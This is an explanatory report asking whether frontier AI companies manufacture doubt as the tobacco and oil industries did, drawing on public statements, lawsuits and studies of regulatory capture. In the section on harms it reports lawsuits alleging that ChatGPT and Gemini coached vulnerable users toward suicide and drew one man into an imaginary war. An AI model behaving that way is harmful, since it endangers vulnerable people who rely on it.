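# Manufactured doubt and frontier AI companies: where the comparison with tobacco and oil fails

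## What manufactured doubt is, and why frontier AI companies seem not to fit it

Manufactured doubt is an industry's deliberate effort to make evidence of its product's harm look unsettled, in order to delay regulation or liability. The best-documented case is the American tobacco industry, which ran such a campaign for about 50 years from 1953. Historians have found the same methods in disputes over acid rain, industrial chemicals and global warming. In the global warming dispute, oil companies publicly questioned what their own scientists had accepted. Scholars and critics have recently asked whether companies that build artificial intelligence do the same.

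Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The comparison with tobacco is difficult because cigarette makers told the public that their product was safe, while the leaders of these AI companies have told the public that their technology could cause human extinction.

### The tobacco campaign, 1953 to 1969

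In December 1953 the chief executives of nearly all the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December, and Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to 14 December. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the survival of their industry. They turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose head, John Hill, persuaded them that supporting science would be better than shunning it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the plan was for the companies to pay for research and amplify the scientists who doubted the link.

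The cigarette makers also agreed not to compete on safety. *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), a D.C. Circuit ruling on the industry's conduct, quotes the planning memorandum, under which no manufacturer would seek an advantage by hinting that its cigarettes were less risky than a rival's, or less likely to cause "you-know-what". While the agreement held, no cigarette maker had a commercial reason to talk about the danger, but companies later abandoned it and sold low-tar brands to worried smokers as the healthier choice.

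On 4 January 1954 the tobacco industry published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954), a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that reached an estimated 43 million Americans. The text is milder than its reputation. The sponsors granted that doctors of professional standing had done the experiments on mice, and said they did not wish to dismiss such work lightly. But they told readers that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on which was to blame, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They said they believed cigarettes did not injure health, and promised to fund research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity", with an advisory board of scientists who had no stake in the industry.

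The body they set up, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. It spent heavily, and some of the science it paid for was good. In 1986 the council said it had supported independent research with more than $130 million, resulting in nearly 2,600 papers, figures that Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) accept in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually decided what to fund, and they rejected proposals that assumed smoking was dangerous or nicotine was addictive. They looked for projects that might shift the blame for lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. The grants were also useful in court. At a 1990 product liability trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

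The public learned what the companies knew at the time largely through litigation. The United States government sued nine manufacturers and two trade organisations in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law, and the trial lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits. *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), the trial judge's opinion, found that the companies had begun in the 1950s to deny and distort a link that they recognised in their internal documents. The appeal court upheld most of that judgment.

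The evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964, but according to Kessler, scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. For about ten years, then, the industry could say with some truth that the experts had not settled the matter. The campaign was still deceptive, because the companies privately accepted much of what they disputed in public. The D.C. Circuit noted that even a partly true statement can be fraud when the speaker means it to mislead.

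The campaign's best-known sentence, "Doubt is our product," comes from a 1969 marketing proposal at the cigarette manufacturer Brown & Williamson. Its writers argued that doubt was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers only guesses about who they were. They wanted to print text about smoking and disease in cigarette advertisements, and the company later drafted such advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

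The memo is weaker evidence of bad faith than the quotation suggests. The first objective in a companion document was to remove a "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer, and the proposal itself referred to getting "the real facts" across. The marketing staff wrote as if the industry were in the right. Other documents prove that the companies knew better. Fred Panzer, a publicist at the industry's Tobacco Institute, described the method more plainly in a 1972 memorandum that SourceWatch reproduces. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had created doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it".

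### The five parts of the template

The tobacco industry and the industries that followed it share a pattern, which this report calls the template. They knew privately about the harm, called publicly for more research, funded science, attacked critics, and stalled.

The tobacco industry insulted its critics and tried to interfere with their work. The Brown & Williamson objectives call the people behind the health claims "publicity-seeking opportunists". Abdalla and Abdalla report that the industry threatened to buy advertisements pointing out flaws in unwelcome studies. They also report that Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds worked with politicians on wording in a federal spending measure to bar funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them.

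All this delayed regulation. Tobacco companies often gained time by offering something weaker in place of a law. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large British-based company, which showed that the companies knew voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labels were ineffective. They promoted the agreements anyway, to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

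Each part of the template yields a prediction that someone can check against another company.

| Part of the template | What it predicts about a company |
|---|---|
| Private knowledge of harm | Internal documents accept a danger that the company denies or plays down in public. Its own research runs ahead of what outsiders know. |
| Public calls for more research | Spokespeople call the question open however much evidence accumulates, and give the need for research as the reason to wait. |
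| Funded science | Money reaches outside researchers through bodies that look independent, and avoids the questions most likely to hurt the product. |
| Attacks on critics | The company or its allies go after the motives, competence or funding of people who report harm. |
| Delay | The company offers voluntary commitments where governments are considering binding rules, and the rules come late or weak. |

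These predictions do not carry equal weight, because a firm that sincerely thought the evidence was poor would also ask for more research, fund some of it, argue with its critics and resist new rules. Manufactured doubt differs from ordinary disagreement only in what the firm privately knows, which outsiders can seldom see. The first study based on tobacco companies' internal documents appeared in 1995, more than forty years after the Plaza Hotel meeting.

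A company that admits the danger can still fit the pattern. By 2007 cigarette makers were telling courts that everybody had always known smoking was bad for them, although nobody had proof. The Stanford historian Robert Proctor explained in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) that this implied smokers who fell ill had only themselves to blame.

### What the AI companies say in public

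OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Anthropic makes Claude. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. People at all three companies speak openly about catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or loss of human control.

Two public letters in 2023 made such talk front-page news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who launched a rival, xAI, the same year. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

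In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent researchers in the field. The statement committed its signatories to nothing in particular, whereas the March letter had called for the companies to take a definite and costly step. It was still extraordinary for company heads to say this about their own line of work, and it is hard to think of a cigarette executive of the 1950s who said anything close to it.

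The warnings continued as the companies grew. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that a 38-page essay Amodei published in January 2026 warned of "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and well. In June, Amodei argued for mandatory third-party testing and for a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

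AI companies' public statements do not seem to fit this pattern. They alarm people, whereas the tobacco industry's Frank Statement reassured them. The tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel agreed not to compete on safety, but Anthropic has built its brand around it. A critic who makes the tobacco comparison therefore has to explain why a company that manufactures doubt would spend years publicly warning that its product may be lethal.

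### How the comparison reached AI

People who made early versions of the argument expected denial. In a 2018 paper, Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considered whether doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) could become a political tool, as doubt about smoking had. The institute summarises the paper in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*. Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which is meant to improve understanding of the subject, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public to bring about some other result. The two are not always easy to tell apart, because the same sentence can serve both purposes.

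Baum thought the tobacco industry's use of doubt could be repeated with superintelligence. Large corporations might build it and would have a strong financial reason to avoid regulation. Plenty of scepticism already existed for them to exploit, and the uncertainty would be hard to remove because nobody had ever built such a system.

Baum also thought the strategy, if AI companies tried it, might work better than it had for tobacco. Outside scientists had studied what cigarettes do to the lungs, but many of the people best placed to judge the danger of AI build it for a living and stand to lose from restrictions on it. Some of the companies also own the search engines and social networks the public would use to follow the argument.

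But in 2018 Baum saw only hints of politicised doubt, among academics protecting their field's reputation and a few technology executives, and nothing on the scale of the climate dispute. In a survey of 45 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across many domains), only two dismissed concerns about the risks. This did not reassure Baum much, because a corporation's public position can differ from that of a project it houses. Scientists at ExxonMobil had confirmed climate change while the company cast doubt on it in its publicity.

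Baum also suggested, in only a few lines of the paper, that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluting firms advertise their care for the environment. That suggestion matches what the companies have said since 2023 better than the paper's main forecast does, but it is much harder to establish whether it also describes their motives.

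In 2021, Abdalla and Abdalla made the comparison by looking at funding. They identified four aims behind the tobacco industry's spending on universities: to look socially responsible, to influence what funded universities did, to steer individual scientists' questions, and to find receptive academics the industry could use. They then looked for counterparts among large technology companies. Their list of companies included OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind, but not Anthropic, which was founded that year. One parallel they drew was with a leaked instruction telling Google's scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

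For the third aim, they went through the published records of research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some time received a grant or award from one of the listed companies. Among those who had written at least one paper on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had. Including graduate funding and past employment raised the shares to 84% and 97%, respectively.

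These figures are better evidence of how far the industry's money reaches than of its purpose. Another 118 professors disclosed too little to classify, and all four universities are among the richest in the field. Professors working on AI of any kind had received company money at the same rate as the ethicists (48 of 83, again 58%), so the figures don't suggest that the companies singled out their potential critics. Abdalla and Abdalla do not allege that they did. They point out that tobacco companies' intentions are known from documents that courts forced into the open, and that no comparable lawsuit had opened the technology companies' files. They claim that funding distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to.

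They also acknowledge the analogy's limits. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much easier to show that smoking kills than that a recommendation algorithm has damaged a democracy. They chose tobacco partly because it provokes disgust, having found that colleagues would not otherwise take conflicts of interest seriously. That may be a fair way to get attention, but disgust does not help us decide whether a given company fits the pattern. Their subject was mainly fairness and the social effects of AI, and the companies' public statements on those topics are much less dramatic than their statements about extinction.

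Amodei drew the comparison in a November 2025 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, citing cigarette and opioid makers as a reason to talk about the dangers of AI. Amodei said those companies knew of dangers, did not talk about them and certainly did not prevent them, and that an AI industry that kept quiet could end up in the same place. Amodei thus accepted tobacco as a relevant standard and implied two duties, to speak about dangers and to prevent them, of which a public warning fulfils only the first.

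### Four claimed disanalogies

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that someone cites as a reason a comparison between them fails. Four disanalogies come up repeatedly when people compare AI companies with tobacco companies.

The most discussed reason AI companies seem not to fit is their incentives. Fear of cancer hurt cigarette sales, but an AI company may attract customers and investors when people believe its models are powerful enough to be dangerous. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that some in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating risks for this reason. In September 2026, the British politician Darren Jones mentioned claims of "marketing hype" ahead of stock market listings, in a letter quoted by City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. If the accusation is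 right, AI companies lack the tobacco companies' motive for denying danger, and their openness about it is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

The harms also differ in timing. Lung cancer was a documented harm because doctors could already count the smokers who had fallen ill, while an AI catastrophe is a forecast harm, which people predict from theory, models, tests or early signs. This difference would matter because doubt about a forecast can be reasonable, and a company that calls for more research may be right that more is needed.

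AI companies also do much of the research into the dangers of their own products, and publish a good part of it. CBS News counted about 60 research teams at Anthropic working on threats, safeguards and economic effects. The case against tobacco rested on the gap between what the companies knew privately and what they said publicly. If AI companies really disclose what they find, they have no such gap.

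The last difference concerns the sincerity of the people who work at AI companies. Amodei maintains that the concerns are genuine, and some employees have given up their jobs over them. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and urged other staff to rethink their work. Sincerity would matter because deception requires someone who knows the claim is false. When the D.C. Circuit decided whether the tobacco companies intended to defraud, it looked at the state of mind of the officers and employees who had made, ordered or approved the statements.

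## Choosing which company, which harm and which past industry to compare

Whether any of these four disanalogies holds depends on which company, harm and past industry someone compares, and a careless choice can decide the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Leaders of different AI companies have said opposite things about extinction. The same company may warn the public about a future catastrophe while contesting in court its responsibility for a death that has already happened. Critics also compare AI with industries other than tobacco.

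### The company

Leaders of the largest technology companies have mostly avoided or dismissed the subject of extinction, unlike the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Company | Speaker | Public statements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | February 2015: superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". May 2023: signs the extinction statement. November 2023: "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." |
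| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | May 2023: signs the extinction statement. January 2026: warns of civilisation-scale damage. June 2026: wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | May 2023: signs the extinction statement. |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | April 2023: the downside is that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". |
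| xAI | Elon Musk | Has warned of extinction for more than a decade. |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | June 2023: "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid. April 2024: nothing that anyone will be working on in the next year comes close to an existential risk. |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos | 2018: the idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped". December 2023: AI is likelier to save people than to destroy them. |
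| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | November 2023: AI is "no different than how microwaves work". |
| Apple | Tim Cook | June 2023: calls for regulation, but does not answer a question about extinction. |

The dismissals all date from 2024 or earlier, so anyone judging Meta, Amazon or Nvidia in late 2026 should look for newer statements.

Only the firms near the top of the table raise the puzzle of why a company would spread alarm about its own product. Zuckerberg, Bezos and Huang have reassured the public, as the cigarette makers did, though they may simply believe what they say. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to get Musk to tone down his warnings about AI. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want policymakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by pushing into AI. This is evidence that Zuckerberg worried about regulation.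 To fit the manufactured-doubt template, he would also have to have privately accepted the danger, and Metz's account is not evidence of that.

Several leaders have changed their tone. Altman called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity almost a year before OpenAI's founding, but *The Intelligence Age*, Altman's September 2024 essay, named only one drawback, disruption to the labour market. In October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how much good AI could do, partly to answer a reputation as a "doomer", and fifteen months later published the essay about civilisation-scale damage. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its chief executive's latest long essay would have reached different conclusions in 2024 and 2026. Zuckerberg became slightly less dismissive, first calling the fear hysterical and later ruling out the danger only for the coming year.

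We can't tell from a leader's softer tone alone whether they have learned something reassuring or now find investors, lawyers and regulators harder to ignore.

Leaders of the same company also sometimes disagree. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and a few weeks later Nadella said there was nothing to worry about. At Google, Hassabis signed the statement and Pichai has spoken of losing control of AI, but several people have reported that co-founder Larry Page privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "sentimental nonsense". A critic can therefore make Google look candid or reckless by choosing to quote Hassabis or Page.

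### The harm

All of these statements are about catastrophic risk, which is a predicted harm, so they are poor evidence of how a company behaves when someone claims its product has already hurt a person. The most serious claims of that kind about chatbots concern suicide.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that the chatbot coached him and offered to help write a suicide note. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports further allegations that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company had rushed the model to market.

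OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), its lawyers argued that a full reading of the chats showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". They wrote that Raine had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and that he had turned to people he trusted, who he said ignored him. They also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.

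OpenAI also argued, according to TechSpot, that Raine's own "misuse" and "unauthorised use" had caused or contributed to the harm, "directly and proximately, in whole or in part". A proximate cause is one close enough to an injury for the law to attach liability to it. According to Gizmodo, he had broken rules that require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for self-harm or get around its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was trying "to find fault in everyone else", including a boy who had used the product as it was programmed to work. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claiming he violated terms and conditions* (Cuthbertson, 2025) reported that Raine's parents had testified to Congress two months earlier.

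OpenAI also took its case to the public in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), where it expressed sympathy, said the family's complaint had quoted the chats selectively, and explained that its reply included "difficult facts" about Raine's mental health and circumstances. It had given the court the transcripts under seal. Three weeks later it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

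Parts of OpenAI's defense resemble the cigarette makers' search for other causes of lung cancer and their later attempts to blame smokers. But a history of suicidal thoughts really is a risk factor for suicide, and almost any defendant in a wrongful death case would bring it up. OpenAI was also disputing the cause of one death, not studies of whole populations as the tobacco companies were, and a defendant can be right about one death even if its product is dangerous.

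Counting deaths can't settle the broader question of whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the company has more than 900 million weekly users. In a group of that size, some people will die by suicide whatever software they use. Researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots, as doctors compared smokers with non-smokers, and the most useful records belong to the companies. The harm in these cases is "documented" only in the sense that the deaths and the conversations are on record, while the parties dispute what caused the deaths.

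Google has relied more on the law than on the facts. In March 2026 a father sued it over the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas. Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes the father's claim that Gemini drew a vulnerable man into an imaginary war over two months. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* said that its models generally did well in such conversations but were "not perfect", and that Gemini had made clear it was an AI. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reported that a spokesperson called the chats part of a lengthy fantasy role-play.

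In May Google asked the court to dismiss the case. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) summarises its argument that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability claims. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reports that by July Google was also arguing that nobody can sue over a hazard in "words and ideas", and was relying on the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

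A judge considering such a motion generally assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, so Google could win without casting doubt on any of the evidence. That might leave the family with no remedy, which is serious, but it isn't manufactured doubt.

The free speech argument had already failed once, at an early stage of a Florida case over another teenager's death. Character.AI, a chatbot company whose founders had left Google and later returned, made the argument. Futurism reported that Judge Anne Conway found the defendants had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the AI behind chatbots) count as speech. *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the judge dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let wrongful death and other claims go ahead. *Google and Character.AI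 agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several such suits. A settlement compensates families sooner, but it spares the defendants a trial at which internal documents might come out.

Those documents matter because the template begins with private knowledge. The 377 flagged messages are one allegation of such knowledge. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026* (2026) describes another, the claim that Gavalas's account set off 38 internal "sensitive query" flags and Google did not step in. If these claims are true, the companies had the means to know that a particular user was in danger. That is different from knowing that the product makes people suicidal, which would be the equivalent of what the tobacco companies knew about lung cancer.

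A suit filed against Google on 4 November 2026 comes closer. BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reported that the parents of a 13-year-old girl say she planned a possible suicide with the company's AI on a school-issued computer. Their lawyers allege in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that executives knew the Gemini model they released in December 2025 was the most dangerous yet and rushed it out to gain on competitors. The claims include fraudulent concealment, but so far this account comes only from the plaintiffs' side.

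The lawsuits in San Francisco offer the best chance of testing such claims against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a judge had brought 13 suits together, including the Raines', partly so that they could share discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. OpenAI asked the public to "reserve judgment" while the facts emerged. The cases have moved slowly, and the court approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

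### The past industry

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Its subject is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Capture overlaps with manufactured doubt, but a company can capture a regulator without disputing any evidence.

The researchers drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, using earlier studies of other industries, reports by campaign groups, and ten months of weekly discussions about the news. The mechanisms fall into five categories:

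- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations;
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who move to the companies they used to regulate;
- pressure on other firms in the market;
- evasion of the law;
- influence over research and public debate.

They then applied the list to 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act.

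The researchers found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and 11 articles with none. Attempts to shape research and debate were among the most common, as were ways around existing law, chiefly companies disregarding or misreading rules on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. In 49 articles they also found a narrative that served to justify capture. The most common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), appeals to the national interest, and appeals to competitiveness (12).

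None of these leading narratives is about whether AI does harm. A company could accept all the evidence against its product and still complain about red tape. Much of what the study recorded is therefore lobbying or law-breaking common to many industries, so citing the total of 249 as a count of manufactured doubt would be a mistake.

Two of the 27 mechanisms are more relevant. "Undermining risks/harms" means disregarding, hiding or minimising the harm that AI does or could do. "Hyping technologies" means promoting what AI can do on the basis of speculation, without evidence. Because Birhane and colleagues keep the two separate, they can record that a company both exaggerates its product's power and plays down its harms, as many critics allege. They have no category for a company that loudly announces an extreme danger. An annotator might label an extinction warning as hype or as "ethics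 washing", their term for posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action. Either label would involve judging whether the company means what it says.

The researchers' choice of articles also affected what they found. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the privately shared articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. They had chosen articles about regulation and capture for the private collection to test their list, yet those 25 articles supply 79 of the 249 instances. News reports are also a poor place to look for secret knowledge or covert funding, because they mostly cover what is already public.

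Two people read each article. At first, they picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some but not all of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. That is a reasonable way to fix misreadings, but because their first labels differed so much, a different pair might well have settled on different ones. Birhane and colleagues also say explicitly that they did not measure whether any mechanism changed a law.

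The study is of little use for judging any particular company. Its "Big AI" category includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI along with Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, so it groups companies whose leaders warn of extinction with others whose leaders dismiss that risk.

The University of Edinburgh announced in *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* that a study had shown AI companies using techniques similar to those of "Big Tobacco, Big Pharma and Big Oil". This somewhat overstates the evidence. The researchers built their list of techniques partly from studies of those industries, so they were bound to find some overlap. To show that AI companies resemble tobacco companies in particular, they would have had to apply the same list to ordinary industries, such as airlines or supermarkets, and find fewer matches.

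The choice of past industry can influence the conclusion. Tobacco has killed millions of people and has few benefits, so the comparison makes almost any resistance to regulation look wicked. Drug companies sell products that save lives and sometimes kill. Thalidomide, a poorly tested drug, caused thousands of birth defects and deaths and led to stricter testing, so someone who starts from that example will probably recommend testing AI before release. Oil is a closer comparison when the harm from AI is a forecast, because oil companies' scientists were predicting damage that had mostly not yet happened.

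Social media may be the best comparison for the suicide cases, since the alleged harm and many of the legal questions are similar. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026) reported that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap must face trial over students' mental health, and that more than 1,000 school districts are making similar claims. In related California cases, the companies and the teenagers suing them have disagreed about whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. This dispute resembles the one about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts.

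To reduce the risk of picking an industry because it gives the answer they want, analysts can write down, before looking at a company's conduct, what the two cases should have in common: whether the harm has happened yet, how much good the product does, and who holds the evidence. Even then, the available examples are biased toward industries that denied real dangers, because those are the ones historians have studied. Firms that disputed an alarm and turned out to be right left no scandal, so they rarely come up as comparisons.

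### Two companies and two harms

OpenAI and Meta are useful to compare because Altman has warned about the risk of human extinction from AI, while Zuckerberg has played down that risk. Both companies also face claims that their products harm young people, with the claims against OpenAI concerning chatbots and those against Meta concerning social media.

| Part of the template | OpenAI, catastrophic risk | OpenAI, users' suicides | Meta, catastrophic risk | Meta, young people's mental health |
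|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge of harm | No gap known: Altman stated the danger publicly in 2015 | Alleged: automatic flags on a user's messages | No evidence that Zuckerberg privately accepts the danger | Alleged: employees said in 2025 that Meta suppressed research on children's safety |
| Public calls for more research | No sign | In part: asks the public to wait for the courts | No sign: plays the risk down without asking for study | Unclear: social media companies point to other causes |
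| Funded science | Unclear | Unclear: consults its own expert council | Unclear | Unclear |
| Attacks on critics | No sign | In part: blames the user and calls the complaint selective | Fits: a senior researcher, Yann LeCun, accused AI leaders of fear-mongering to capture regulators | Alleged: retaliation against whistleblowers |
| Delay | Fits: opposed a California safety bill in 2024 | Unclear: added parental controls a month after the Raine suit | Fits: opposed the same bill | Fits: sued to block a California law |

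The law in the last cell is meant to protect minors from social media addiction. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported in November that Meta had challenged it together with Google and TikTok.

Delay is the part of the comparison that fits most often, but honest firms also seek delay. Private knowledge of the harm is unproven in all four columns. The funding row is almost blank because studies such as Abdalla and Abdalla's combine money from many companies and don't link it to a particular harm.

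A result in one column does not establish the result in another, because different people may handle the two subjects and the company stands to lose different things. OpenAI's frankness about extinction does not show that it would be open about what it knows about teenagers, nor does its blaming a dead boy for breaking its rules show that it is insincere about extinction. Similarly, Meta's last column is about social media and should not be used as evidence of what the company knows about AI.

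## Do warnings of danger profit the companies that give them?

Fear hurt cigarette sales, but it may help to sell AI, because a model that could endanger the world sounds capable enough to write good software. If fear does help sales, the companies' warnings are poor evidence of honesty. But fear may also put customers off and lead to new laws. In that case, warning people harms the companies' business, and they deserve more credit for doing it.

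### When a warning pays

A warning is profitable for a company when:

> gain from looking capable > added cost of regulation + added cost of liability + added cost of public hostility

Each term compares what happens after the warning with what would have happened if the company had kept quiet. The gain comes from the customers, investors and recruits whom the warning attracts. The added cost of regulation is the rise in the probability of a law multiplied by what the law would cost the company. The added costs of lawsuits and public hostility are calculated the same way.

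The figures in this table are invented, and are in millions of dollars.

| | Cigarette maker | AI company raising money | Same AI company facing a strict bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from looking capable | −300 (smokers quit) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Added cost of regulation | 20% × 1,000 = 200 | 5% × 10,000 = 500 | 20% × 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Added cost of liability | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Added cost of public hostility | 100 | 300 | 300 |
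| Net result of warning | −1,000 | +1,000 | −500 |

The cigarette maker loses in every row. The AI company makes a billion dollars from its warning while it is raising money, and loses half a billion when legislators are considering a strict bill. Those two columns differ only in how much the warning changes the chance of a costly law. With these figures, the warning loses money if it raises that chance by more than 15 percentage points. Whether an executive profits from a warning could therefore change within months, even if their view of the danger stays the same.

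For this reason, what a company says while a strict bill is pending is better evidence of its beliefs than what it says while raising money.

The condition leaves out two possibilities. New rules can be a net gain for an established company if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The benefits of a warning may also go to other firms. If Amodei convinces investors that AI is extraordinarily powerful, they may buy shares in Nvidia, while the public's anger falls mostly on Anthropic.

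### The advertising argument

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted by Richard Seymour in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026). Critics who engage in it accept a seller's inflated claims about a technology's power and spread them by worrying about them. In Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, the hosts went further, saying that people talk of technology ruining us all "when they're selling something". Executives do have something to sell, though journalists who repeat their inflated claims may not.

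People who call the warnings marketing tend to combine three claims: that warnings raise a company's value, that executives give them for that reason, and that they distract the public from harm AI is already doing. Any of these could be true without the others. A frightened scientist may raise the company's value by accident, an executive may give warnings in order to raise it and fail, and either might draw attention away from present harms. Only the claim about motive would make the warnings resemble manufactured doubt, which is deliberate by definition.

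Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, focuses mostly on how the warnings support the companies' value. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to sell the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. On this view, the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", so it makes no difference whether Amodei is sincere, and the risks may also be real.

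Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and reports themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. This counts somewhat against the argument that warnings profit the companies, because in advertising they pay for and control, they apparently talk about getting more done rather than about danger. But commercials are aimed at consumers, and a warning might still work on investors.

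Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI agents benefit AI companies by winning press coverage and impressing investors. Marx considers the companies' damage to the environment a greater threat.

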